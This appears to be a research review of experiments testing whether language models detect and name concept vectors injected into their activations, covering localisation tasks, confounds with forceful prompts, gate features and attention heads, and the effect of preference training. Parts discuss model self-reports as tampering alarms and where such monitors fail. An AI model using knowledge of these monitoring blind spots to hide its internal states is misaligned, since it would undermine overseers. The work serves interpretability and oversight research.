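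Godet, too, replaced the yes-or-no question with a localisation task, in which models had to identify which of five sentences had received the injection. Even models with about a billion parameters did better than chance, and Gemma 3 27B reached 98% with an injection at layer 18. So models that gave meaningless answers about whether an injection had happened could still use its effects to locate it.

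Both tasks tell the model that an injection exists, which makes them unlike monitoring. Zou and colleagues added the option "none" and kept the text identical with and without an injection. Averaged over six ways of labelling the ten possible positions, Gemma 3 12B named the right position in 66% of trials with an injection and correctly answered "none" in 88% of trials without one. The figures for Llama 3.1 8B were 44% and 63%. Results depended heavily on the labels, and with digits in shuffled order, Llama answered "none" in only 13% of trials without an injection. The researchers kept only the 300 concepts that each model located best, so these rates overstate how well a model would do with an arbitrary vector.

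### Reports that an injection occurred, without its content

A model's response to an injection may carry little or no information about the injected concept. Lederman and Mahowald tested this by examining the models' wrong guesses. A model with partial access to the content should make related mistakes, such as "boat" for "ocean". Instead, 3,542 of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses (74.8%) were "apple". Llama's most common wrong guess was also "apple", at 21.3%.

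Qwen seems to treat "apple" as a default word. Asked to "Name a word", it gives "apple" a probability of 97%. But Llama gives "apple" only 0.01% on the same prompt, and Qwen itself gives it little probability when shown the injection prompt without an injection, so the paper only partly explains the apple guesses. Qwen's other wrong guesses were more concrete than the injected concepts (4.06 against 3.70 on a five-point scale) and more pleasant. They look like words a model produces easily when it has to give an answer.

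In the priming experiment, the researchers replaced the model's initial "Ok." with the concept they were about to inject, such as "Bread." This improved the model's ability to name the concept more than its ability to report the injection. Qwen's correct identifications rose by up to 17.7 percentage points, from 6.1% to 23.8% at layer 35, while its detections rose by at most 11.4 points. Some of this is unsurprising, since the conversation already contained the right answer. The result shows that a change can affect naming more than reporting, but the two are not fully independent, because reporting also improved.

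They also tried switching the vector off at the end of the prompt. Qwen reported injections about as often as before, but it mentioned the concept much less when the injection was at layers 50 to 90. This supports the idea that the active vector pushes the concept's name into the reply after the model has reported an injection. But at layers 20 to 40, which include the layers where detection works best, switching the vector off made no significant difference to how often Qwen mentioned the concept. At least at these layers, the name must come from traces left in the processed prompt.

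The last experiment measured how far into Qwen's reply its guess appeared. Wrong guesses came about 12 words in. Correct guesses came about 15 words in when the injection was at layer 20, and about 43 words in when it was at layer 35. Qwen often committed to "yes" with its first word. The delay is consistent with Qwen saying "apple" unless the vector has had time to steer it to another word, but also with Qwen recovering the concept slowly.

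*Introspection or entropy?* reached a similar result by asking models whether they detected a thought about "oceans" while injecting either "oceans" or a concept with a very different meaning, such as "masquerades". None of the 14 models moved significantly further towards "yes" when the injected concept matched the one in the question.

The evidence supports the view that the first "yes" usually does not depend on the model having identified the concept. The main evidence against this is that Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' Qwen model could often pick the injected concept from a list, though they accept that this need not involve recognising an injection. Some concepts are also easier to detect than others, since Gemma reported some of Macar and colleagues' concepts in every trial and others in none.

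This limits what the models can contribute to monitoring, but a model that detects an anomaly can still be useful even if it can't identify it. To identify what someone injected, an overseer should use a probe or another external method rather than rely on the model's account.

### Injections and strange prompts

Singh and colleagues ask whether the models respond to interventions specifically or to anything unusual. They set two conditions for strong introspection. *Privileged access* requires the model's report to depend on internal information that nobody could recover from the input alone. *Second-order computation* requires the report to come from a representation about another representation, such as "my normal state has been changed", rather than from ordinary processing of the task.

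An experiment by Ji-An and colleagues shows how easily a test can fail the first condition. They gave a model sentences with labels computed from its own activations and asked it to label new sentences. The model did well, but Singh and colleagues found that a simple classifier could match it using only the word vectors from before the first layer. The labels followed the meaning of the sentences. When they derived labels from an arbitrary direction instead, the model did little better than always choosing the more common label.

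Concept injection satisfies the first condition, because nothing in the text reveals the vector. It is less clear what a correct answer shows, because in Lindsey's design "someone altered my activations" and "something is unusual" are true on exactly the same trials. Singh and colleagues separated the two with a third kind of trial, which they call "gaslight". In these trials, the researchers tell the model in the prompt that it is obsessed with a concept, as in the sushi example, but they inject nothing, so the correct answer is that there was no injection.

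This table shows how often each model claimed an injection when it could choose only between "injection" and "no injection".

| Model | Nothing done | Vector injected | Prompt only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.6% | 35.8% | 32.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0% | 10.9% | 48.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0% | 0% | 3.8% |

Gemma was more than four times as likely to report an injection after the obsessive prompt as after a real injection. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern, detecting real injections with few false alarms on ordinary trials, but they also labelled many prompt-only trials as injections. Qwen2.5-72B detected no injections.

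A model with only two options might choose "injection" as the nearest description of an odd situation. The researchers therefore added "prompt manipulation" as a third option. With one wording, Llama 3.1 70B performed near chance and leaned towards "injection". Qwen3-32B mostly answered that nothing had happened. With a second wording, in the form of a dialogue, Llama 3.1 70B gave these answers:

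| What the researchers did | "Nothing" | "Injection" | "Prompt manipulation" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.1% | 11.7% | 22.3% |
| Injected a vector | 21.5% | 40.2% | 37.6% |
| Changed the prompt | 55.0% | 17.3% | 27.7% |

When Llama noticed an injection, it attributed the change to the prompt almost as often as to an injection. Its answers still carry some information, since it said "injection" more than twice as often after a real injection as after a changed prompt. In the bottom row, Llama said that nothing had happened in 55% of trials in which the prompt openly told it to be obsessed with something. That mistake concerns visible text, not access to activations. The test must therefore partly measure whether a model can sort the trials as instructed, so a poor score is weaker evidence about its internal signals than it seems. Singh and colleagues conclude only that success in the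 original task doesn't establish introspection, not that these models lack it. They expect that training could teach models to tell the two interventions apart.

The localisation task has the same problem. Readers of Godet's post repeated the task with visible changes to a sentence instead of an injection. When asked which sentence contained the injected thought, Qwen2.5-14B chose the steered one 90% of the time, but it also chose a sentence with typos 100% of the time and one in French 87% of the time. When the same list included both a steered sentence and a misspelled one, it chose the misspelled one in 94% of trials. Warning the model about decoys hardly changed this. The question still mattered, because when the prompt asked the model to pick a sentence but didn't mention injections, it chose the steered one only 28% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

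The models do not report every visible oddity. In the priming experiment, the model appeared to have given the strange reply "Bread." to an explanation of the procedure, yet neither Qwen nor Llama claimed an injection on trials without one. Zou and colleagues also found that models rarely picked a position just because the concept's name appeared there in the text. The models may respond to a strong pull towards a concept, which an obsessive prompt and an injected vector both have and a single stray word lacks, but that would not explain the typos.

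This dispute matters to an overseer because forceful prompts can trigger far more reports than injections do. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 conversations contain an injection and 500 contain a prompt as forceful as the obsessive one. At Gemma's rates, the model would report about 1 of the injections and about 243 of the prompts. These reports could not serve as evidence of tampering by themselves, but they could still be useful to an overseer who can read the prompts and set aside the cases they explain.

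### Causal bypassing and the meaning of introspection

A report can be accurate without depending on the state that it describes. Morris and Plunkett (2025), in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, compare two causal chains:

intervention → internal state → report

intervention → report

In the second, which they call causal bypassing, the intervention changes the state and separately causes the report. For instance, fine-tuning a model to take risks might also teach it the sentence "I am risk-seeking". The model could then repeat that sentence correctly without detecting the tendency itself. Such a stored statement may be wrong in situations that differ from the training data, while a report that depends on the current state is more likely to stay accurate.

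Morris and Plunkett argued that the detection half of Lindsey's experiment largely avoids this problem, because the injected vector has no obvious connection to a model's claim that it received an injection. The other half, in which the model names the injected concept, does not avoid the problem.

They later added a note that even the evidence for detection might be unsound. A commenter had suggested that a model might say "yes" only so that it could go on to mention the concept. The prompts that let Opus discuss any concept, or penalised Gemma for naming one, make this less likely. So does the mismatch test in *Introspection or entropy?*, where the models could answer only "YES" or "NO". But the shifts in that test may have been noise, so it doesn't support detection.

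Even a report that depends on the altered state would not satisfy Singh and colleagues' second condition. They note that judging whether a sentence is positive or negative also depends on internal activations but is not considered introspection. Zou and colleagues disagree, holding that a report of an internally caused change can meet Lindsey's criteria and so count as introspective access. On this view, a component that detects anomalies can be the means of introspection rather than a rival explanation. Lederman and Mahowald add a precedent from psychology, Nisbett and Wilson's account of people who notice that something has affected them and then invent a plausible story about what it was.

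Much of this disagreement is about the word "introspection". Two researchers could agree on every component and every error rate and still disagree about whether to call the model's report introspection. Whatever the report is called, an alarm's usefulness depends on whether the signal follows the altered state, how often unusual prompts trigger the signal, and whether the model reports it.

*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), the most recent of these studies, shows a serious weakness in a model's reporting of an injected pain state. The state changes the model's behaviour, and a probe can still read it at the point where the answer forms. After training, the model can name the state without error. Without that training, the study's procedures produced no more reports than matched controls, apart from one excess of 2.2 percentage points, even when the researchers asked while the state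 was present.

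## The features and attention heads behind the reports

Two groups have looked for the components that turn an injected vector into a report. Macar and colleagues mostly studied features in the MLP layers of Gemma 3 27B, while Zou and colleagues studied attention heads in three smaller models. Their accounts differ, partly because the two tasks require different things of the network.

### From the injected vector to the default "No"

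Macar and colleagues injected the concept at layer 37 of Gemma's 62 layers. To find out which later layers matter, they replaced the output of one attention layer or MLP at a time with its average output in runs without an injection. Replacing the output of the layer 45 MLP lowered detection from 39.0% to 24.2%, the largest drop, while replacing that of any single attention layer changed little. They also copied outputs from runs with an injection into runs without one, and only the layer 45 MLP raised detection significantly. This MLP also had the largest effect when they injected the concept at layer 29, so its importance doesn't depend on one particular distance from the injection.

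To look inside the MLPs, they used transcoders with about 262,000 features per layer. Each feature has an encoder direction, which determines how active the feature is, and a decoder direction, which it adds to the residual stream in proportion to its activity. A feature's direct push on the answer is then

attribution = activation × decoder direction · (unembedding of "Yes" − unembedding of "No")

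For example, a feature with an activation of 2,000 and a dot product of −0.001 lowers the logit of "Yes" relative to "No" by 2. Gate features are late features that promote the default answer "No", and the researchers took the 200 features with the most negative attribution as candidates.

They use the word "ablation" in an unusual sense here. Instead of setting a feature to zero, they return it to the value it has in a run without an injection, by adding this correction to the MLP's output:

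correction = (target activation − current activation) × decoder direction

An injection suppresses the gate features. Switching the top-ranked gates back on during injection trials reduced detection from 39.5% to 10.1%. In clean runs, where nothing was injected, setting the gates to the values they have under an injection made the model report one in up to 25.1% of trials. Suppressing the gates is therefore enough to produce some reports, but fewer than a real injection produces.

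Resetting the 200 features that most strongly promote "Yes" to their values from clean runs barely changed detection, and copying their values from injected runs into clean runs produced almost no reports. The model seems to report an injection mainly because a push towards "No" has weakened.

### The gate feature L45 F9959

The top-ranked gate is feature 9959 in layer 45 (L45 F9959). In ordinary text, it is most active just before an emphatic "no", as in "can't say no" or "a resounding NO". On the injection question, it is most active when there is no injection. Its activity falls as the experimenters add or subtract more of a concept vector, so a plot of activity against injection strength forms an inverted V.

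A single feature cannot easily produce this curve. It takes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a threshold, so if one input grows steadily, the feature's activity can rise or fall but can't do both. Earlier features have to do part of the work. In a toy version, let x be the strength of the injection along one direction:

gate = max(0, 10 − 2 × max(0, x) − 2 × max(0, −x))

The gate's activity is 10 when x = 0 and 4 when x is 3 or −3. The first subtracted term stands for an earlier feature that responds to a push along the direction, and the second stands for a feature that responds to a push the opposite way. If the experimenter removes the first feature when x = 3, the gate's activity returns to 10.

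Macar and colleagues call the real counterparts of these earlier features evidence carriers. They searched for features whose activity grows with injection strength and correlates with whether the model reports and names the concept. The features' decoder directions also had to lower the activity of the top gates. Evidence carriers are most common at layer 38, just after the injection, while the gates lie in layers 45 to 61. Some carriers are specific to a concept. For example, injecting "granite" activates a feature for geological terms, and injecting "constellations" activates one for astronomy. Other carriers respond to interjections and informal transitions, and many different injected concepts activate them.

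The researchers tested the carriers' link to the gate L45 F9959 with six concepts at a strength of 4. The gate's activity was between about 1,700 and 2,300 with the carriers active, and rose to between about 3,800 and 5,950 when they returned all the carriers to their clean values. Resetting only the top 5% of carriers also raised it substantially, while resetting features weakly linked to the gate made almost no difference. The rise itself is unsurprising because the search had selected carriers partly for decoder directions that suppress gates. The size of the rise and the comparison with weakly linked features are more informative.

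The same thing happened with "trees", which Gemma detected in 97% of trials, and with "monuments", which it never detected. For concepts Gemma tends to miss, the carriers still suppress the gate, but less strongly. The activity of the gate, L45 F9959, correlates much more strongly with injection strength (−0.85) than with detection (−0.23).

No small group of carriers is essential. Returning 441,000 of them to their clean values cut detection from 38.6% to 13.8%, while intervening on fewer than 200 gates cut it further. The 441,000 carriers are about 7% of the roughly 6.3 million features in the 24 layers after the injection. Copying the values of all the carriers into clean runs led to reports in only about 10.5% of trials, compared with 25.1% for the gates. If the carriers were the gates' only source of evidence, these two figures should be closer. The gates may also receive evidence through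 attention layers, or through parts of the MLP output that the transcoders don't reproduce.

A separate calculation gives some support for both the circuit and this possibility. It estimates how much of the injection's effect on the answer passes through each feature, by multiplying two rates of change:

contribution = (change in feature per unit of injection) × (change in answer per unit of feature)

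Macar and colleagues calculated each feature's contribution by multiplying how much the feature rises per unit of injection strength by how much each unit of the feature raises "Yes" relative to "No". For example, a feature with values of 3 and 0.1 contributes 0.3. They summed these contributions over injection strengths from zero to the one used. Among the MLPs, layer 45 contributed most consistently, and L45 F9959 was the main gate in the resulting graph for "bread". Attention at layers 39 and 61 also contributed for several concepts, although replacing one attention layer at a time had not revealed this.

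Two other gates behaved the same way. One of them, in layer 50, is most active before "no" in set phrases such as "look no further". In the version of Gemma that had only been pretrained, the inverted V was much weaker for L45 F9959 and absent for the other two.

### Tests of a single "yes" direction

A simpler explanation to rule out is that some concept vectors happen to point along a direction that makes the model agree with whatever it is asked. Detection would then depend only on the vector's projection onto that direction.

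To test this, Macar and colleagues divided their 500 concepts into 242 that Gemma detected in at least 32% of trials and 258 that it detected less often. They averaged the vectors in each group and took the difference between the two averages as the best candidate for such a direction. Any concept vector v is then the sum of a part along this direction d, scaled to length 1, and a remainder:

v = (v · d) d + remainder

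The experiment swapped either the projection onto d or the remainder between detected and missed concepts. Suppose d is the first axis, a detected concept is (5, 2) and a missed one is (1, 3). Swapping the projection turns the detected concept into (1, 2), and swapping the remainder turns it into (5, 3). If only the projection mattered, the model should detect (1, 2) as rarely as (1, 3), and (5, 3) as often as (5, 2).

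| Vectors injected | Often-detected concepts | Rarely detected concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 66.1% | 8.8% |
| Projection swapped with the other group | 39.0% | 34.2% |
| Remainder swapped with the other group | 44.4% | 32.8% |

The projection onto the chosen direction and the remainder matter about equally. Because this result could depend on a poor choice of direction, a second test used the direction that best predicted detection rates in a regression. In that test the remainder mattered more. Swapping it cut detection of the often-detected concepts from 65.3% to 31.6%, while swapping the projection cut it to 49.6%.

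They also tested opposite vectors. For a pair of concepts A and B, they injected A − B in some trials and B − A in others. If a larger projection on one direction made "yes" more likely, at most one of the two vectors could trigger detection. Both triggered it in 23.3% of 1,000 pairs of often-detected concepts, compared with 3.2% of pairs of rarely detected ones. This test alone can't rule out that the model detects a large push in either direction along a single axis, but the swaps are evidence against that too.

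At intermediate layers, the direction that separates the two groups favours words such as "facts" and "knowledge" over "confused" and "ambiguous". When the researchers steered Gemma along it on ordinary prompts, the replies became more assertive and less cautious, but no more surprised. They then computed the same kind of direction from activations at layer 45, seven layers after the injection. Steering along that direction also made the replies more surprised. Something resembling a response to novelty therefore seems to develop between the two layers, although the evidence is another model's ratings of the replies' style.

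A concept may therefore be detectable partly because its vector makes the model more confident, and so more likely to say "yes". Projection on the group-difference direction explains 31% of the variation in detection rates between concepts, and the raw concept vectors explain 44%. The activity of 4,500 features in the layers after the injection explains 62%, which suggests that these layers compute something that no simple readout of the vector captures. The vector's length predicts detection poorly, and longer vectors were, if anything, slightly less likely to be detected, so Gemma is not applying the simple norm rule described earlier.

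These tests all used the injection question. They show that the effect on that question isn't a simple push along one direction, but not that the effect is limited to that question. A gate's decoder direction lowers "Yes" relative to "No" whatever the question. If an injection also suppresses the gates on other questions, it will make "yes" more likely wherever the default answer is "no". Other groups found shifts of this kind in Llama, Mistral and Qwen models, and suppressed gates are one possible explanation.

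### Why naming the concept uses later layers

Macar and colleagues studied how well Gemma names an injected concept, separately from whether it detects one. They started its reply with a claim to have detected a thought and let the model complete the sentence with the concept, a method they call forced identification. As they moved the injection to later layers, detection rose until the middle of the network and then fell, while forced identification kept improving towards the end.

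The difference makes sense because a vector injected at a late layer can still push the concept's name into the reply, but cannot affect the earlier carriers and gates that a yes-or-no answer depends on.

Interventions on the features also affect detection and forced identification differently. Returning the gates to their clean values reduced detection by about three quarters but reduced forced identification by only a fifth, from 57.7% to 46.2%. Doing the same to the carriers reduced detection by 64% and forced identification by 34%. This would be expected if some carriers are features for geology or astronomy, which hold information about the concept as well as evidence that something has changed. The mechanisms for detection and identification are therefore largely separate after the carriers but share some of their input.

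### Finding the altered position

Zou and colleagues used the localisation task described earlier, in which a model is given ten labelled words and must answer with the label of the altered one or with "none". They tested Qwen3-4B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. They added the concept vector at only one word, at layer 3 in Qwen and layer 0 in the other two, and compared the logits of the eleven allowed answers at the first token of the reply. At that point the model has written nothing, so its own output can't provide evidence of the change, and no second model has to interpret its answer.

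The researchers first looked at the activations at the last token of the prompt, layer by layer. In the middle layers, trials in which the model would answer "none" began to separate from trials in which it would name a position. The ten positions became clearly distinguishable from one another only later, and fairly abruptly, at layer 24 of 36 in Qwen, 17 of 32 in Llama and 29 of 48 in Gemma. This suggested looking before that layer for heads that influence whether the model reports a change, and at that layer for heads that select the position.

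The researchers trained a mask that selects exactly 32 heads from the earlier layers. One version selects heads whose outputs from a run with an injection make the model name a position when copied into a clean run. The other selects heads whose outputs from a clean run make the model answer "none" when copied into a run with an injection. Because the mask selects heads for their combined effect, it can find heads that have little effect individually. The selected heads, which the researchers call gate heads, make up 3% to 4% of each model's heads, and the two versions share about half of them.

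| Model | "None" despite an injection | The same, with clean gate heads | Position named without an injection | The same, with injected gate heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.7% | 81.5% | 10.6% | 41.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.3% | 60.7% | 37.2% | 69.3% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 23.8% | 80.7% | 12.2% | 62.6% |

The effects are large in both directions. Random groups of 32 heads from the same layers had smaller effects, and the selected heads' effects carried over to label sets not used in the search. Llama is the weakest case because, even with its heads unmodified, it outputs a position in more than a third of trials without an injection.

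The position itself depends on far fewer heads. Zou and colleagues replaced the output of one head at a time and found that most heads made no difference to accuracy, but one in Llama and two in each of the other models did. These router heads lie in the layer where the positions become distinguishable. When there is an injection, they direct more attention from the end of the prompt to the token just after the altered word.

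To check that this attention determines the answer, the researchers injected a vector at one position and forced the router heads to attend to the token after a different word. Qwen then named the redirected position in 63% of trials, Llama in 70%, and Gemma in only 36%. Gemma named the actual position of the injection in 28%. With digits in their normal order, it named the actual position more often than the redirected one. Other parts of Gemma must therefore also carry information about the position.

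### How gate heads and router heads interact

The most informative experiments gave the two groups of heads conflicting outputs. In one, the researchers set the gate heads to their clean outputs and the router heads to their outputs from a run with an injection, so information about the position was available but the gate heads carried no sign of a change. Qwen answered "none" in 76% of trials, Llama in 54% and Gemma in 74%, not much less often than with clean gate heads alone. A model can therefore have information about where the change is and still not report it.

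The other experiment combined outputs from two different injections in a clean run. For example, the gate heads' outputs might come from a run with an injection at word 3, and the router heads' outputs from a run with an injection at word 7. The models named the router heads' position, here word 7, in 38% to 40% of trials and the gate heads' position in only 3% to 5%. So the gate heads strongly affect whether the model reports an injection but supply very little information about where it is.

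The roles of the two groups of heads overlap. When the researchers replaced the router heads' outputs with clean ones in runs with an injection, "none" answers also became more common (from 24% to 38% in Gemma). Zou and colleagues describe the two roles as the heads' main contributions but accept that both groups can affect how often a model reports a change.

Some concepts are easier to locate than others, and the way attention heads score tokens may help explain why. A head scores each earlier token by taking the dot product of that token's key and the head's current query. Only the part of a change in the key that lies along the query affects the score. With a query of (1, 0), adding (0, 5) to the key changes nothing, while adding (2, 0) raises the score by 2, although it is the smaller change.

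The gate heads behaved in much the same way. For concepts that the models located well, the main change in the keys was 8% to 22% larger than for concepts they located badly, but its projection on the query was 20% to 80% larger. The resulting change in the attention score at the right token was 1.8 to 5.3 times as large. Whether a model reports a change thus depends more on the change's direction than on its size, at least among concept vectors injected at the same strength.

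The changes also have to pass through the heads' outputs to affect the answer. The researchers removed the five largest components of the change in what each gate head reads from other tokens. Correct answers fell from 48% to 5% in Qwen and from 84% to 14% in Gemma, but only from 69% to 57% in Llama, which seems to rely on other routes as well.

### Random directions

If direction matters this much, most directions might have no effect. Zou and colleagues replaced the concept vectors with 600 random directions at the same layer and strength, and ran 180,000 trials per model.

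| Model | Correct position, random direction | Any position named, random direction | Any position named, no injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.8% | 3.4% | 3.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.7% | 24.9% | 30.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0% | 4.6% | 6.7% |

The models failed to locate the random vectors, and they named a position no more often than when nothing was injected. This is further evidence against a rule based only on length. The researchers conclude that the mechanism responds to what was injected, not just to the presence of a change, and they take this as evidence against a generic anomaly detector.

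The comparison favors the concepts, because the researchers kept only those that each model located best and did not screen the random directions. A fairer comparison uses the concepts that the models located badly. On the same label setting, Qwen found the right position for these in 1.7% of trials, hardly better than for random directions. Llama found it in 21.0% of trials, compared with 6.7% for random directions, and Gemma in 18.3%, compared with 0%. The selection of concepts therefore explains much of the contrast in Qwen, but in Llama and Gemma even a poorly located concept differs from a random direction.

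The strength of the injection also matters, and the researchers had chosen it to suit concept vectors. In Lindsey's experiment, Claude Opus 4.1 occasionally reported random vectors, but only when they were much longer than the concept vectors it could detect. The models may therefore be much less sensitive to random directions, but not completely insensitive to them.

High-dimensional geometry makes this plausible. Gemma 3 27B's residual stream has 5,376 dimensions, and in a space that large, a random vector of length 1 typically has a projection of only about 0.014 on any given direction. A mechanism that responds to a limited set of meaningful directions would therefore pick up very little of a random vector. It could also respond to a forceful prompt that pushes the activations along the same directions, so the result is compatible with Singh and colleagues' finding that models confuse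 such prompts with injections. They describe the models' reports as generic anomaly detection, having observed that the reports don't distinguish between causes. The mechanism could still be selective about directions, as the random-direction control suggests.

### Why the two studies found different components

Macar and colleagues found an important MLP layer but no critical attention head, while Zou and colleagues found small sets of heads with large effects. The table lists the main differences between their experiments.

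| | Macar and colleagues | Zou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Gemma 3 27B | Qwen3-4B, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B |
| Place of injection | Layer 37 of 62, including the end of the prompt | Layer 0 or 3, at one earlier word |
| Question | Is there an injected thought, and what is it about? | Which of ten words changed, if any? |
| Scoring | Another model grades the reply | Logits of eleven allowed answers |
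| Interventions | One layer at a time, and groups of MLP features | Groups of 32 heads, and single heads |

Where the vector is injected probably matters most. Macar and colleagues follow Lindsey's procedure, in which the vector is also present at the last token of the prompt, where the model begins its answer. An MLP at that token can respond to the vector directly. In the localisation task, the vector is at an earlier word and the answer comes at the end of the prompt. Only attention can move information between tokens, so some heads have to be involved.

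Testing components one at a time also misses cases where one component can make up for the loss of another. Suppose that two heads each add 3 to the logit of "Yes" relative to "No", and that the model says "Yes" when the total exceeds 2. Removing either head leaves 3, so the answer stays the same, but removing both leaves 0 and changes the answer. Macar and colleagues replaced whole attention layers, but only one at a time, while the gate heads in the other study are spread over four to eight layers. They tested single heads indirectly, by training probes to separate often-detected from rarely detected concepts and checking whether the probes did better after a head had added its output. Accuracy changed by an average of −0.1 percentage points across 50 heads. This shows that no single head adds much information about which concepts the model will detect, but a group of heads could still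 be necessary for detection. Macar and colleagues suggest redundancy as one possible explanation and say that the role of attention remains unclear.

Selecting heads jointly has the opposite weakness. A search for the 32 heads that most change the answer should find a strong group if there is one, and that group may include heads that favour "none" for reasons unrelated to injections. The comparison with random groups and the tests on new concepts and words rule out a chance result, but they don't show that the heads respond specifically to altered activations. An ordinary question with "none" among its options would be a useful control. Zou and colleagues leave open whether the same heads respond to other internal disturbances or take part in free-form reports, and they did not study the MLPs.

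One criticism of transcoders is that they are separately trained approximations, so their features may not match the model's own computation. This is a fair objection to the labels and counts of the carriers. The count of "hundreds of thousands of weak carriers", for example, might partly reflect how a particular transcoder divides up the activity. The objection applies less to the gate interventions, which leave Gemma's own MLP running and add only a correction for the chosen features. It doesn't apply to the layer 45 finding, which came from replacing the MLP's real output. Gemma 3 27B is the main subject largely because suitable transcoders were openly available for it, so there is less evidence that other models have the same circuit, although the heads recur in three model families.

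The two accounts are therefore compatible. Heads could bring evidence of a change forward to the end of the prompt, where MLP features could turn it into an answer. Nobody has yet shown this in a single model on a single task. The two accounts also use "gate" differently. A gate feature promotes "No", whereas the gate heads were selected only for their effect on the choice between a position and "none". In both cases, returning the component to its clean state suppresses the report.

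### Whether either circuit is a general anomaly detector

Both circuits meet the causal requirement for an internal detector, because intervening on gate features or gate heads substantially changes the report in both directions. The evidence is weaker for individual carriers, because carriers affect the report only in very large numbers.

Neither circuit clearly covers a wide range of anomalies. In Gemma, the carriers respond to many concepts and the gates respond to pushes in opposite directions, but dozens of the 500 concepts never produced a report. The gate heads do worse, since the reports that depend on them did not respond to random directions at all. Both circuits are more accurately described as detectors of certain injected concepts than as anomaly detectors.

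A detector should also stay inactive on normal inputs, but the individual components look less specialised than the whole circuit. L45 F9959 becomes active before "no" in ordinary writing, so a low value may only mean that "no" is unlikely to come next. A carrier for geological terms presumably responds to an article about granite as well as to an injected "granite" vector. Gemma's lack of false alarms on the standard prompt may therefore depend on the prompt, which makes "No" the default and mentions no geology. Recording the carriers and gates while Gemma processes Singh and colleagues' obsessive prompts, which led it to report an injection in nearly half of the trials, would test this. If those prompts activate the same carriers and suppress the same gates, the circuit responds to any unexpectedly strong concept, whether it comes from an injection or from the prompt.

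Singh and colleagues require more than this for introspection in the strong sense, which they compare to reflection in programming. An ordinary program uses the values in its memory, while a reflective program can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on them. Singh and colleagues want mechanistic evidence of a process for monitoring states that researchers can separate from the process for using them, and they cite the work on carriers and gates as a first step. Zou and colleagues offer their crossed experiments as indirect evidence of this separation, because information about the position was not enough to produce a report. However, any task with a "none" option requires some way to withhold an answer, which need not involve a representation of the model's own state.

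It is also unclear whether a circuit found with injections helps models report states that arise naturally. Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, trained small models to report the value of one of their own neurons, attention weights or sparse-autoencoder features. They tested the reports on values that arose naturally from text and on values they had overwritten. In their view, a model that succeeded only on overwritten values would be detecting anomalies without reading its ordinary state. In models that learned to report both, overlapping but distinct sets of attention heads carried the two kinds of signal. The set for natural values was often larger, while the heads for overwritten values often worked like gates, attending to the relevant token only when its value had been overwritten.

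The attention heads in these models may not correspond to those in the injection experiments, because the models received training that Gemma, Llama and Qwen did not, and because a single neuron's value is far simpler than a concept. But the results show that a network can handle the two kinds of signal partly through different components. A monitor attached to gates or carriers found with injected vectors might therefore miss a harmful state that arises from the model's own processing.

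## How training creates, strengthens and changes detection

In the version of Gemma that had only been pretrained, replacing the output of the layer 45 MLP had no meaningful effect on detection, although this layer matters most in the finished model. Some later stage of training must build the circuit, or at least connect it to the model's answer. Macar and colleagues looked for that stage in OLMo-3.1-32B, whose developer published a copy of the model after each stage.

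### The stage at which detection appears

Pretraining teaches a model to predict ordinary text. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it to imitate example answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains it on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. OLMo's last stage is reinforcement learning. Macar and colleagues injected Lindsey's 50 concepts into the copy of OLMo from each stage and compared the true and false positive rates.

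The pretrained and supervised copies often claimed an injection, whether or not there was one. At strength 4, the supervised copy was 11.5 percentage points less likely to claim an injection when there was one than when there wasn't. The DPO copy was the first to tell the two cases apart. Its false positive rate was close to zero, and its true positive rate was 9.8 points higher.

DPO differs from imitation in what it rewards. For each pair of answers, it minimises

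loss = −log σ(β × (gain of the preferred answer − gain of the rejected answer))

An answer's gain is the increase in its log probability compared with a frozen copy of the model. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a scaling constant. Suppose training raises the log probability of the preferred answer by 1 and lowers that of the rejected answer by 2. The difference between the gains is 3, and with β = 0.1 the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.55. If training raised both log probabilities by 1, the loss would stay at 0.69. Imitation only makes the example answers more likely, without comparing them with rejected answers.

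The researchers briefly trained the supervised copy on 5,000 pairs from OLMo's own preference data, changing one thing at a time to find out which part of the training matters.

| Training | True minus false positive rate (points) |
|---|---|
| Standard DPO | +14.4 |
| A different loss that also contrasts the two answers | +14.3 |
| DPO without the frozen copy | +12.8 |
| DPO on the pretrained model, skipping supervised training | +8.4 |
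| DPO with preferred and rejected answers shuffled at random | +0.6 |
| No further training | −11.5 |
| Imitating the preferred answers | −13.5 |
| The same, with a penalty for drifting from the original model | −15.6 |
| Imitating the rejected answers | −16.2 |
| DPO with preferred and rejected answers reversed | −21.8 |

Every run that contrasted the answers in the right direction produced some discrimination, and none of the imitation runs did. Reversing the preferences made the model worse than at the start. The result for shuffled pairs is harder to interpret, because a model scores about zero whether it claims injections at random or never claims one. Shuffling removed nearly half of the gap between the starting point and standard DPO, so part of the improvement doesn't depend on which answer people preferred.

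The subject of the training data mattered less. When the researchers left out one domain at a time, such as safety, code or mathematics, the difference stayed between +8.3 and +14.2 points. When they trained on a single domain, it ranged from +3.8 points for safety data to +14.9 for multilingual data. The model therefore doesn't seem to learn detection from examples about its own nature.

These effects are small, though. Even after standard DPO, the model both reported the injection and named the concept in only 7% of trials. The result also depended on DPO's β parameter, and the discrimination disappeared at β = 0.5. When the researchers applied DPO to the pretrained Gemma, the best run reached +4.6 points, compared with +38.2 for Google's finished model. Google's training must include something else that helps. Macar and colleagues say they did not identify the mechanism behind the change.

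### A new detector or a more disciplined report

DPO could have created a component that responds to injections, or it could have taught the model to base its answer on an internal response that already existed. Greater caution alone is an unlikely explanation, because if a model reports injections equally often whether or not one is present, caution would normally just lower both rates.

The gate features support the first possibility, since their characteristic response to injections was weak or absent in the pretrained Gemma. But the researchers examined all versions of Gemma with transcoders fitted to the finished model, and these transcoders may describe the pretrained model less well. There is also evidence for the second possibility from OLMo, since Rubin and colleagues found that a related OLMo model could locate an injected vector by the end of pretraining, well before any preference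 training.

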